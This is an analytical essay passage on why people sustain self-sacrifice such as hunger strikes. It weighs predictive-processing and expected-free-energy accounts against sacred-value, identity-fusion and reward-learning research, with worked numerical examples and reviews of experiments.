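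Friston would probably answer that organisms minimize surprise on several timescales, including evolutionary time. People could then have inherited a readiness to adopt their group's expectations, much as they may have inherited a love of approval, and that readiness is now fatal to a few of them. If so, the belief "I exist" must be less firm than its place at the top suggests.

How serious this problem is depends on how we interpret the principle. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the first, the principle describes a mechanism that every self-organizing system must have, which makes a person who deliberately starves himself to death an awkward case. On the second, it means only that we can describe any such system as if it minimized free energy. This reading is compatible with a hunger strike but doesn't explain it.

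The word "optimism" is also confusing here. Van de Cruys and colleagues call predictions such as "I am fed" optimistic because they describe a better state than the present one. Fisher and Hohwy object that an agent can just as well predict gloomy outcomes and act to make them true. A striker who predicts his own death and then brings it about is an example.

### Expected free energy

So far, the agent has only responded to errors. To choose between plans, it needs a way of scoring futures that it has not yet experienced. In 2015, Friston and colleagues proposed that it compares the expected free energy of each plan, which one can write as

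G(plan) = D[Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o | C)] + E[H(o | s)]

The first term is the risk and the second is the ambiguity. Q(o | plan) is the probability of observation o if the agent follows the plan, and P(o | C) is the probability the agent would prefer it to have. D measures how far apart these two distributions are. It is the sum of Q × ln(Q/P) over all observations, and is zero if the distributions match. In the second term, s is the hidden state of the world, H is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew that state, and E averages that uncertainty over the states the agent expects to reach. The agent is most likely to choose the plan with the lowest G.

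The agent's preferences appear only in P(o | C). In the standard models, C is a table of numbers, separate from tables A and B, which hold its beliefs about what each state looks like and how the agent's actions change one state into another.

The formula gives a clearer answer to the dark room problem. Suppose an agent sitting in such a room distinguishes three outcomes, and gives a preferred probability of 0.90 to being in the light and fed, 0.09 to being in the light and hungry, and 0.01 to being in the dark and hungry. If it stays, it is certain to be in the dark and hungry, so the risk is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. If it leaves, it has an even chance of finding food, and the risk is

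0.5 × ln(0.5/0.90) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.09) = 0.56

Outside the dark room, the agent can see clearly whether there is food. The ambiguity there is zero, so the agent should leave, even though the room is more predictable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might have different preferences.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer Sun and Firestone by emphasizing curiosity, which follows from the same formula. If the agent in the example had no favourite among the three outcomes, staying would score 1.10 and leaving 0.41, so it would leave just to find out whether there was any food. If what it saw outside were noise that revealed nothing about the food, the ambiguity would be 0.69, the total for leaving would rise to 1.10, and the agent would have no reason to go. The formula therefore rewards observations the agent can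 learn from, rather than any kind of stimulation.

Curiosity might account for much of the mathematician's career, but a hunger striker learns very little from another day without food, so his preferences have to explain his choice. Two prisoners might both believe that a fast to the death has an even chance of winning their demands. The first gives a preferred probability of 0.6 to victory, 0.3 to losing without having given in, and 0.1 to giving in and eating, so fasting has a risk of 0.16 for him and eating has a risk of 2.30. The second gives 0.3 to victory, 0.1 to losing without having given in, and 0.6 to giving in and eating, so his risks are 1.06 for fasting and 0.51 for eating. If ambiguity makes no difference, the first man will probably fast and the second will probably eat, although they agree on the facts.

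The formula measures how closely the outcomes an agent expects match the distribution of its preferences, not simply how much it would like those outcomes. If the first prisoner were certain to win, the risk of fasting would be 0.51, which is worse than with even odds, because a certain victory matches his divided preferences less closely. Certain victory has the lower risk if his preferences are lopsided enough. With 0.98 on victory and 0.01 on each of the other outcomes, a certain victory has a risk of 0.02 and an even chance has a risk of 1.62. A modeller who wants to describe a single-minded man therefore has to choose a C that heavily favours one outcome.

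### Whether the theory needs desires

Yon, Heyes and Press warn in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that trying to explain everything by mismatches between expectation and reality may leave important parts of behaviour unexplained. Junker and colleagues think that defenders of predictive processing have developed two theories without properly separating them. In the "optimistic" version, a person has only predictions of varying precision. The "preference" version uses expected free energy, and Junker and colleagues argue that the preferences in C are desires under another name.

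They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue around it. It correctly learns to expect blue, while its preference for red stays the same. Because the agent stores beliefs and preferences separately, it can expect one thing and want another. In the same way, a prisoner can learn to expect his cell and still want to leave it, and a hunger striker can want to hold out while thinking he will probably crack. In the optimistic version, the striker's self-doubt would be a lack of the precision that is supposed to keep him fasting, whereas in the preference version it is a belief about his weakness, which he can hold while still preferring not to give in.

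Not everyone accepts this reading. In their 2022 textbook on active inference, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that when an agent prefers one plan to another, it just believes that it will carry out the preferred plan. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution, and that whether a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it. The numbers in C work like desires because they guide the agent's choices and don't change merely because the agent finds that the world is different. Junker and colleagues say that Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer reached a similar conclusion in 2022, when they argued that some terms in the formula for expected free energy act as desires in the ordinary sense.

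The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2026) takes a similar middle position in a review of the same textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. Lundh answers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had recently repeated the dark room objection, by replying, as Friston did, that surprise depends on the model and that human models include a preference for light. But he struggles to follow the textbook when it redescribes what an organism values as a belief that its preferred states are likely. He doubts that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely and insists that a prescription cannot be reduced to a description. His defence against the dark room objection therefore relies on preferences, which the optimistic version tries to do without.

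Junker and colleagues argue that defenders of predictive processing have to choose between a simple theory and a complete one. The simple theory has only predictions, and it struggles to explain how people learn what to want. The complete theory adds preferences, which makes it resemble reinforcement learning, and it also has to explain where the preferences in C come from. Researchers have written much more about how A and B change with experience than about C, and under Sajid's proposal agents come to like obstacles. Junker and colleagues think a defender could borrow a theory of value learning from elsewhere, but only by giving up the ambition to explain the whole mind by prediction. Predictive processing would then describe how a striker acts on his preference for loyalty, but conditioned reward or a love of approval might have to explain the preference itself.

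Both versions also have trouble with a striker who wants food more than anything else and still refuses it. The optimistic version rules this out, because the prediction with more weight wins by definition. Even a tie is a problem. In the example with hunger and the fast, the two errors are equal when "I keep the fast" has a precision of 9. Junker and colleagues compare such cases to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and has no reason to move towards either. People do get out of such ties, and some philosophers think they do it by forming an intention, which is neither a belief nor a desire. The preference version could treat the chosen plan as the intention, but then the intention contains nothing beyond the beliefs and preferences that selected it. Junker and colleagues note that other philosophers think an intention can control what a person does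 even against his strongest desire. A vow to fast to the death looks very much like such an intention.

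## The view that devotion to a cause is not a weighing of rewards

The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and their colleagues think that people often do what a cause requires because they believe it is right, and that what they stand to gain or lose makes little difference. Someone who has made a vow may never weigh it against eating a meal. If this view is correct, premise 1 of the objection is false, and an explanation doesn't need to find enough pride, praise or precision to make up for two hundred missed meals.

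### Sacred values and devoted actors

A sacred value is a commitment that a person refuses to trade for material goods. It can be religious, such as God's commandments, or secular, such as the presumption of innocence. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) adds that people resist social pressure to give up such values, overlook ways out of a conflict over them, and care no less about values that are far away in time or space. He calls people devoted actors if they hold a sacred value and also feel at one with a group that shares it.

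Refusing to trade something is different from wanting it very much. Suppose a prisoner gives the success of his cause 1,000 points and a good meal 6. By those scores, he shouldn't betray the cause for one meal, but he should for 167 meals. He should also eat a meal today if that lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point, since he gains 6 points and loses 5 on average. A man who holds the cause sacred would refuse both the 167 meals and the meal today.

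A theory of costs and benefits can imitate this refusal by ranking the cause above everything else, so that food matters only when the cause is unaffected. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) mentions such rankings, which economists call lexicographic preferences. The learning rule could not produce one, because it builds values out of finite rewards. The ranking is also too strict, since a striker who had it could never read a novel if writing another letter to a newspaper might help the cause slightly. A rule such as "never wear the uniform" is easier to live with, because it excludes certain acts and leaves him free to weigh the rest.

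Researchers who studied American students concluded that their values were only "pseudo-sacred", because the students would trade them for something like saving many lives. Atran answers that people in real wars die for their values and give up their families for them. But someone who put a very large, finite value on the cause would make the same sacrifices. To distinguish that person from someone who wouldn't trade the cause for anything, researchers have to offer people something in exchange for it.

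### Money that makes a peace deal worse

*Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which Palestinians and Israelis responded to proposed compromises over issues they considered sacred. Adding a material incentive increased violent opposition to the compromise. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

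Atran describes a larger series of surveys, including this work, that covered more than 5,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2013. In one example, Palestinians would give up the right to return to their former homes in Israel as part of a two-state deal. One representative sample considered that deal, while another considered the same deal with $10 billion a year for the Palestinian state for 100 years. In other versions, each Palestinian would receive compensation. More than four-fifths of Palestinians held the right of return sacred, and nearly half of the Israeli settlers would not trade any land in the West Bank for peace. The more money the deal included, the more disgust people felt and the more they supported violence.

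When Atran proposed such a deal to Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, Abu Marzouk refused, and he grew angry when Atran added American aid to the offer. "We do not sell ourselves for any amount," he said. But he called an Israeli apology for 1948 important "as a beginning".

A reward theorist can reply that the insult in an offer is itself a negative reward. A man who would gladly help a friend move house may take offence if the friend offers him five dollars. To explain the surveys, the insult has to grow faster than the value of the money, because if it were fixed, a larger sum would still be better than a smaller one. Suppose a refugee values giving up the right of return at −100 points, and an offer worth x points brings an insult worth −1.5x. The whole deal is then worth −100 − 0.5x, so every extra dollar makes it worse. This is plausible, because a bigger bribe makes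 it plainer that the other side thinks he can be bought.

Atran's own interviews give the reply some support. Hamas officials indicated that they could accept a practical arrangement if Israel apologised, took back a token number of refugees, and paid *diya*, the traditional compensation for a death or an injury. So money might help when it acknowledges a wrong, even though it did harm when offered in exchange for giving up a right. Atran also thinks that devoted actors seek "ontological significance", meaning security and recognition for who they are as a group. A reward theorist would count recognition as a reward and say that the apology would provide some of it.

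Most of these deals were hypothetical, so people lost nothing by refusing them. One exception was the Israeli government's real offer of compensation to settlers for leaving Gaza, which they fiercely rejected. Whole populations seem readier to bargain. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals combined everyday benefits, such as freedom of movement, with access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Such averages can hide a minority who would refuse every deal, but they suggest that many people will bargain over a package that includes holy places.

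### Selling one's beliefs for cash

Berns and colleagues used real money in a study of 43 adults, 32 of them in a brain scanner. Participants first read 124 statements one at a time, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". They then chose one statement from each of the 62 pairs of opposites. Afterwards they learned that they could auction their choices. For each one they could refuse to sell or name a price from $1 to $100. If they named a price, they rolled dice for a number up to 100, and if it exceeded the price, they sold the choice for the number rolled, in dollars. At the end they had to sign a list of their beliefs in which the opposite statement replaced every choice they had sold.

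Participants put a price on an average of 59% of their choices, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. Berns and colleagues classed the rest as sacred. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same answer for 96% of their sacred choices. They said 73% of these were based on right and wrong, compared with 28% of the choices they had offered for sale.

The main scans were from the first reading, before participants knew about the auction. Statements about sacred values produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which was also more active when people made choices they later explained in terms of right and wrong. These statements also produced more activity in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies link to retrieving rules. Statements that people would later sell produced more activity in parietal areas associated with costs and benefits.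 Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve their sacred values as rules rather than calculate what they are worth.

However, the sums were tiny. A participant's payment was the average over all his choices, including the ones he kept. With 62 choices, renouncing God could earn him at most $1.61, and only about 80 cents on average if he asked for the lowest price. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that each item was worth little, but point out that they told participants to think in terms of $1 to $100. Fewer people named prices as these approached $100, and they infer that a higher limit would have changed little. But a person whose price for renouncing God is a million dollars would not have named one, so the experiment could not distinguish him from a person who has no price.

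The scans are also inconclusive, because participants were only reading, and someone can recall a rule while reading a sentence but still weigh it against other things when deciding. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, which researchers often link to reward, did not differ significantly between sacred statements and the others. So the experiment gives some evidence that people think of rules when they read about sacred values, but little evidence that they decide without weighing value.

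### Supporters of an armed group in the scanner

Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, asked people directly about dying. They surveyed 146 men in Barcelona's Pakistani community and picked out 45 who agreed with jihadism, approved of violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. Thirty of them, all supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks, agreed to a brain scan. The researchers counted a value as sacred if the man would not give it up for any material incentive or under social influence.

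In the scanner, each man rated from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for six sacred values and six others. One item was that nobody must ever caricature the Prophet Muhammad. Ratings averaged 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others. The men answered faster about sacred values (4.7 seconds versus 5.5) and showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and parts of the parietal cortex. Earlier work links these areas to self-control and to weighing costs and benefits. The difference in activity remained when Hamid and colleagues controlled for response time, emotion, familiarity and how much the men thought about each issue.

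A very large value would probably produce much the same result, because people don't need to deliberate for long when they value one answer far more than the others. Hamid and colleagues themselves suggest that people may have worked out such answers in advance and stored them, which resembles the stored values of a model-free learner. They also found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with a man's willingness to die for a sacred value, and many researchers think this area compares the values of options. They compared each man's six most important sacred values with six randomly chosen ordinary ones, so importance and sacredness varied together. They leave open whether a value becomes sacred because it is important.

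In a second experiment, the researchers falsely told the men that other Pakistanis in Barcelona were less willing to fight and die for some of the values. The men then lowered their own ratings, and the drop did not differ significantly between sacred and other values, although they reported more outrage when the value was sacred. Hamid and colleagues infer that peers may not be able to change a sacred value but can change what people are prepared to do for it. This willingness is what matters for a hunger strike, and it seems to depend partly on what other people think, as theories of social reward would predict.

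No one in the study had to fight, and it had no comparison group of less radical people. The brain data also don't rule out posturing, although Hamid and colleagues think they appear to. A man who automatically gives the answer his friends expect would also respond quickly and with little deliberation. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a recent review, calls this study and *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) the most direct neural evidence on the subject, but warns that the participants in both were chosen for their extreme views.

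The companion study dealt with social exclusion. According to Atran's summary of this line of work, when people felt excluded, they began to treat as sacred those values that had been important to them but that they had been willing to trade. If so, a need to belong may help make a value sacred, even if the person later loses friends by holding to it.

### Fighters in Iraq

People at a front line have already taken risks, so what they say about dying deserves more weight. For *The devoted actor’s will to fight and the spiritual dimension* (Gómez, López-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2017), researchers including Atran interviewed fighters in northern Iraq. According to the University of Michigan's *The will to fight for and against ISIS*, the first interviews took place in February and March 2015 and included captured fighters from the Islamic State (ISIS). Gant News reports that the later, quantitative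 part sampled 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arabs, all fighting ISIS.

*Willingness to fight and die* (Horgan, 2017), a commentary on the study, identifies the fighters' motives as commitment to sacred values, readiness to forsake their own kin for those values, and belief that their group was spiritually stronger than the enemy. The fighters raised the subject of spiritual strength themselves. Atran recalls that the researchers asked them to show how formidable a group was by making a figure on a tablet larger or more muscular. ISIS fighters and members of the PKK, a secular Marxist-Leninist Kurdish group, threw the tablets down and said that material strength was irrelevant.

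The most devoted fighters said they would abandon even their comrades if their comrades gave up the value they were fighting for. This is hard to explain if they fight for their comrades' approval, although a fighter might still take pride in being what his comrades used to admire. Elsewhere, Atran has written that people almost never kill and die just for a cause, and that they do it for each other. Both kinds of fighter seem to exist, since Atran cites other researchers' work on Libyan militiamen, some of whom identified mainly with a small group of comrades.

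Atran says that the researchers checked the fighters' answers against casualties and time spent at the front, since people may not act as they say they would, and that only the PKK matched ISIS. This is better evidence than a questionnaire filled in at home. But 56 men is a small sample, and a man who has already risked his life for a cause has good reason to say that he always would. The fighters may also have been thinking about how to win. Atran argues that committed insurgents have beaten armies with four to ten times their resources, and a fighter who believes this could prize spiritual strength because he thinks resolve improves the odds.

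### Identity fusion

Devoted actors also feel at one with their group, which psychologists call identity fusion. To measure it, researchers ask people to choose from pictures of a small circle for "me" and a large one for the group, with different amounts of overlap. Those who choose the picture with the small circle fully inside the large one count as fused. According to *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities*, ordinary identification with a group switches off when people think of themselves as individuals. A fused person instead keeps his personal and group identities active at once, so he may feel a threat to the group as a threat to himself.

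The psychologist William Swann and colleagues tested this in 2010 with a version of the trolley problem. They asked Spaniards whether they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save several compatriots it was about to kill. Fused people were more willing to jump than others. They would also jump to save other Europeans, but not Americans.

*The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* found that over 70% of the activists in its sample were fused with their group, compared with 41% in Swann's original study. The fused activists were also more willing to say they would die for a fellow member, but they were responding to a hypothetical trolley dilemma. And if around four people in ten are fused with a group, fusion alone cannot explain why only 23 of several hundred protesting prisoners in the Maze went on hunger strike.

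Atran thinks that fusion and sacred values are most powerful in combination. He reports surveys that asked people how willing they were to make sacrifices, including fighting and dying:

- In two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, about a third of residents both held Islamic law sacred and were fused with a family-like group of comrades. Only these people scored above the middle of the scale.
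- In Gaza in January 2025, a survey of 500 people found the same pattern among roughly a fifth of the population, who held Islamic law sacred and were fused with Palestine.
- In Taiwan in 2025, 49% of 613 reservists, emergency workers, community leaders and others whom an invasion would directly involve were fused with Taiwan and held democracy sacred. They too were the most willing to make sacrifices.
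- In Spain only 12% of people were devoted to democracy in this way, and they stayed below the middle of the scale even after researchers reminded them of terrorist threats.

These results replicate the pattern in very different societies, though all come from Atran's own network of researchers. They also fit Byrnes's theory of social reward, in which the reward from a friend's approval is the product of how close the friend is and how important the matter is. Both would be high for a man who feels at one with his comrades and knows that the cause is sacred to them.

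A study of 35 Spanish prisons that Atran describes also bears on extinction. Jihadists said that their fusion with their group and their religion had not weakened since sentencing, on average 56 months earlier, while members of violent Latino gangs said that theirs had. Prison had separated both from their comrades, so something other than daily praise must have kept the jihadists loyal. But the study relied on prisoners' accounts of their past, and a believer can pray in a cell and feel that God approves, whereas gang members may need others around them to gain honour. Fusion with a group can also fade, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* indicates.

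### Whitehouse's theory and the charity runners

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse built fusion into a general theory of self-sacrifice in *Dying for the group* (2018). People fuse with those who share their biology, as in a family, or who have been through the same intense experiences, especially painful ones. Fusion by itself is often harmless, but according to the summary in *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, it tends to lead to self-sacrificial violence when people also think that their group's existence is under threat. Researchers later examined what terrorists had written or said and added two further factors, hostility towards another group and norms that condone violence.

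This account fits the Maze prisoners fairly well, because they had suffered together and believed that the government was trying to destroy their standing as political prisoners. The mathematician is a poor fit, since she has no enemy and perhaps no group. The account also doesn't rule out reward, because if shared suffering makes a comrade feel like a brother, saving him could be as rewarding as saving a brother.

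*The motivation to sacrifice for a cause reflects a basic cognitive bias* (2018), one of 29 published commentaries on Whitehouse's article, objects that people often make extreme sacrifices without fusion or an outside threat. In some charity fundraisers, for instance, people exhaust themselves, endure pain and risk injury. The commentary suggests that the motive is a general bias in how people think rather than an adaptation for conflict between groups.

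*The Martyrdom Effect* (Olivola and Shafir, 2013) supports the idea of such a bias. People were willing to give more to a charity when they expected to suffer while raising the money than when they expected it to be easy and pleasant. The effect also appeared in a laboratory task with real money and real pain. It seems to arise partly because suffering makes a contribution feel more meaningful.

Running a painful race is very different from starving to death, and runners get admiration and a finish line. Still, the experiments raise a problem for simple calculations that count a day of fasting as −1. If suffering for a cause makes the contribution seem more worthwhile, some of the hunger striker's pain may count in favour of the strike. A reward theorist could allow for this, but would have to stop counting pain only against an action.

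### Sophie Scholl's reasons

On 18 February 1943 Sophie Scholl, a member of the White Rose resistance group, threw anti-Nazi leaflets into the atrium of the University of Munich. The Gestapo arrested her with her brother Hans and gave her the chance to save herself by recanting. She refused. In prison she asked a cellmate what her death mattered if it would awaken thousands of people. The Nazis executed both her and Hans. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen uses her case in *Dying for a Cause* to examine what people aim at when they die for something.

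Many psychologists would say that people who sacrifice themselves for a cause want to matter. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues attribute suicide terrorism to a "quest for significance", a desire to count for something in the eyes of one's group. Some attackers had recently lost a job or done something shameful, and a programme for imprisoned Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka seems to have worked by giving them other ways to matter, through vocational training. Kauppinen finds this evidence inconclusive because researchers sometimes count the violent death of a relative as a loss of significance, when anger or a desire for revenge would be a simpler explanation.

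Kauppinen thinks Scholl could instead have reasoned that the tyranny had to end, even if she lost many years of happiness as a result. Her aim would then be to make the world less bad. In his view, resisting the Nazis did make her life more meaningful, but she needn't have resisted them for that reason. If an easier way to have a meaningful life came along, someone who wanted only meaning would switch to it, and for Kauppinen this would show that the person had never been committed to ending the tyranny.

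Kauppinen also imagines a life in which Scholl recants, survives the war and spends five decades documenting Nazi crimes, which might have been more meaningful than the life she had. So even if she had cared only about meaning, it isn't clear that she would have had to choose death. Motives can also change. Kauppinen suspects that Hans at first wanted his life to matter, and that this desire faded into the background once he had committed himself to the resistance.

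Someone who dies for a reason in this sense can still weigh costs and benefits. Terence MacSwiney, an Irish republican who starved himself to death in 1920, wrote during his hunger strike that "the fruit will exceed the cost a thousand fold". Most of those benefits would go to other people. He added that the thought made him happy, and a reward theorist would say that this happiness kept him going. Kauppinen can accept that MacSwiney was happy without accepting that he starved for the sake of the feeling. MacSwiney was happy because he thought his death would help Ireland, and if he had come to believe that it wouldn't, his happiness should have disappeared.

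Atran expects devoted actors to hold out whatever their chances, but on Kauppinen's account a person who dies for a reason can change her mind when the facts change. If someone had convinced Scholl that the leaflets were strengthening the regime, she would presumably have stopped handing them out. She might still have refused to recant, because recanting would have meant saying something she believed to be false.

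## Which observations can tell these explanations apart

Sophie Scholl's refusal to recant fits all five explanations. A learning theorist can suppose that her upbringing made honesty rewarding, and Byrnes could add that she would have felt ashamed in front of her brother. A third possible explanation is that recanting would have left her too far from the person she wanted to be, and a fourth is that she firmly predicted she would refuse. Atran could say that the truth was sacred to her. But if she had recanted, we could have kept any of these explanations by assuming that she feared death a little more. To choose between them, we need observations that at least one of them rules out.

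### The charge of emptiness

The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement, the strengthening of actions that lead to reward. In a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, Noam Chomsky listed ordinary activities that nobody seems to reward. People talk to themselves and play music when they are alone, and children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves, because these activities feel rewarding. In Sun and Firestone's account, Chomsky replied that this is either false, since talking to oneself may not be rewarding, or trivially true, since anything a person does would then count as rewarding.

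Sun and Firestone think that predictions about oneself face the same dilemma. Friston replied to the dark room problem that people don't expect to be in dark rooms. That reply is false if people make no such predictions about themselves. If they do make them, a theorist can also explain dancing by a prediction that one won't stay still, giving to charity by a prediction that one will do good deeds, and Sands's fast by a prediction that he would fast.

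The other positions are open to the same charge. Nobody else can observe the admirer a hunger striker imagines, so a theorist can give that admirer whatever standards fit what the striker did. The theorist could say that he was imagining Sands if he holds out, or his mother if he eats. A theorist who relies on setpoints can likewise choose the setpoint for integrity after seeing what the striker did. Sacred values also explain little if the only evidence that a man held a value sacred is that he refused to give it up.

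Hayden and Niv raise a similar worry about value in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). Researchers usually infer how much people value things from what they choose. But people also choose things because they just looked at them or chose them last time. A theorist could allow for this by saying that an apple's value is different after an orange than before it. Hayden and Niv object that if value can change with every recent event, it explains nothing that the events and choices don't already explain.

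Van de Cruys and colleagues reply to their critics that it is just as circular to say that people give to charity because they want to act charitably. They argue that most theories of motivation assume a fixed list of goals, such as autonomy and status, while predictive processing at least describes how people could acquire and lose goals. They also claim that predictive processing is highly testable. Once we specify an organism's body, its surroundings and the states it initially expects to be in, everything else, including how it will act and when it will instead revise an expectation, has to follow from its attempts to reduce prediction error in the long run.

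This works well for a simulated agent, because a programmer writes down its initial expectations, but nobody can do that for a newborn child. If we conclude from the Maze strike that people are born ready to adopt their group's expectations, we can't then use the strike as evidence for the theory. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention, as independent evidence, that depression seems to go together with both greater realism and weaker motivation. We would expect this if optimistic predictions drive action, but a reward theorist would also expect someone who foresees little reward to make less effort.

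A more practical remedy is to measure the key quantity before the behaviour it is meant to explain. Researchers could ask each prisoner at the start of a fast how sure he is that he will continue. If high precision sustains a fast, the confident men should last longest. To test explanations based on social reward, researchers could measure how strongly each man reacts to praise and eye contact. A broad framework such as reinforcement learning may survive any result, but some results would rule out particular models within it.

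### Whether an arbitrary goal can act as a reward

If people can come to desire states that have nothing to do with their bodies, reaching such a state should affect the brain much as a reward does. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, using meaningless pictures as goals. An earlier version of the study, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), describes the pictures as abstract fractals, each seen only once before it became a goal. Participants then had to learn which choices led to the goal picture.

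In a study by McDougle and colleagues, people learned to reach a picture, though less well than they learned to earn points. Reaching the picture produced signals like those for reward in brain circuits that use dopamine. The researchers also found evidence that areas of the prefrontal cortex involved in executive control, which keeps a person's current task in mind, may help shape the response in these circuits.

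The boy in Belfast needed years of songs, funerals and applause before holding out became rewarding. The fractals had no such history, so an outcome can apparently start acting as a reward as soon as a person adopts it as a goal. This supports the setpoint view, but a learning theorist could reply that most people have received approval for following instructions since they were small. The conditioned reward could then be "doing what I was asked", with the fractal only a sign of success. Rigoli leaves open whether verbal instruction is a way of acquiring ends separate from pairing and imitation.

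Another way to separate goals from rewards is to ask people to look for something bad. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) pointed out that in most choice experiments, the best option is also the one people are trying to find. In three behavioural studies and one brain-imaging study, they sometimes asked participants to pick the worst option. An option's fit with the current goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than its reward value did, although separate brain signals reflected expected reward.

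This weakens many earlier claims that brain activity reflects how much people want something. If a hunger striker's goal is to refuse whatever the prison offers, a better meal might produce a stronger signal because refusing it serves his goal better. A brain scan could then suggest that he valued the meal. However, people who pick out the worst option in an experiment don't have to face the consequences of choosing it.

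In another paper, Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, tried to measure how much reaching a goal adds to ordinary reward. They started from the observation that winning $1 feels better if the alternative was nothing than if it was $10. The usual explanation is that the brain rescales each reward to the range on offer:

rescaled reward = (points − lowest points) / (highest points − lowest points)

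Molinaro and Collins suggest instead that people receive an extra, all-or-nothing reward for having picked the best option available:

total reward = ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × points

The goal reward is zero if a better option was available. Otherwise it equals the highest reward in points. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the goal counts.

Their largest data set came from an experiment by Bavard and colleagues, in which 800 people learned to choose between symbols in fixed pairs. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. In each pair, the better symbol gave the prize 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Participants then had to choose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They picked the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time. The less valuable symbol seems to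 have gained appeal from having been the right answer in its original pair.

In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, people tended to prefer symbols that sometimes lost money to symbols that sometimes won it, if the losing symbols had been the best available during learning. They chose the winning symbols only 40% of the time. Of the 75 participants, 47 had schizophrenia or a related disorder. A prisoner whose options are all bad might similarly become attached to the least bad one.

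Both formulas can explain these choices. Molinaro and Collins's formula fitted better in these two data sets and slightly worse in a third, with 60 people. For a fourth design they had only simulations, which were consistent with their formula. They therefore designed an experiment for which the two formulas make different predictions.

Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. The three symbols in each set appeared together 20 times. The middle symbol of the first set also appeared another 20 times with only the low one, and the middle symbol of the second set another 20 times with only the high one. Rescaling gives both middle symbols the same value, because (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) is 0.5. But if ω is 0.5 and the goal reward is 86, a middle symbol brings 68 when it is the best one available and 25 when it isn't. The first is the best in half of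 its 40 appearances, so it averages 46.5, while the second is never the best and averages 25.

When people chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. They estimated its worth at 56 points, compared with 39 for the other. Molinaro and Collins's formula fit about 83% of the participants best, and rescaling fit about 9% best. The result held when Molinaro and Collins repeated the experiment with 55 new people, and again in a control version with 50.

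These experiments make it likely that reaching a goal is itself rewarding. But the goal was to pick the best symbol, which usually also meant getting the most points. The average ω in the data sets was between 0.46 and 0.56, so goals seem to have added to ordinary rewards without replacing them.

### Curiosity, hunger and electric shocks

Many reward theorists think that ideas and bodily needs compete in the same brain circuits. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing this in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. Participants, who had eaten nothing for at least two hours, saw either a short video of a magic trick or a picture of food. They rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were about the trick or how much they wanted the food. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six. If they accepted and won,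 they might learn the secret or get the food at the end. If they accepted and lost, they could expect an electric shock, set beforehand to be uncomfortable but not painful.

In the first experiment, 32 participants took more risks for tricks that made them more curious and for food that they wanted more. A rise in the rating multiplied the odds of accepting the gamble by about 3.2 for curiosity and 3.1 for food. A second experiment, with 29 people, addressed whether curious people might have misjudged the risk, and found no sign that curiosity changed how they estimated their chances.

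Lau and colleagues then scanned 61 people, and gave about half of them trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, responded more to the sight of a trick, question or food when people went on to accept the gamble than when they rejected it. While they were deciding, the upper striatum and a midbrain area containing dopamine neurons were also more active if they accepted. Activity differed little between food and curiosity, although a tiny part of the nucleus accumbens responded slightly more to food.

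So people will risk some discomfort for useless knowledge, and their brains seem to handle that decision much as they handle a decision about food. This fits the mathematician's curiosity rather well. Lau and colleagues showed that hunger and curiosity can each outweigh the threat of a shock, but no participant had to choose between food and the secret of a trick, so we don't know from this study whether curiosity can outweigh hunger. They also warn that activity in the striatum may reflect something other than reward.

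The same problem arises in *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, in which people chose to look at images of death, violence or harm. Their choices were associated with activity in the striatum and other areas, but the paper urges caution about calling such images rewarding. Researchers who took every response in the striatum as proof of reward would be repeating Skinner's mistake.

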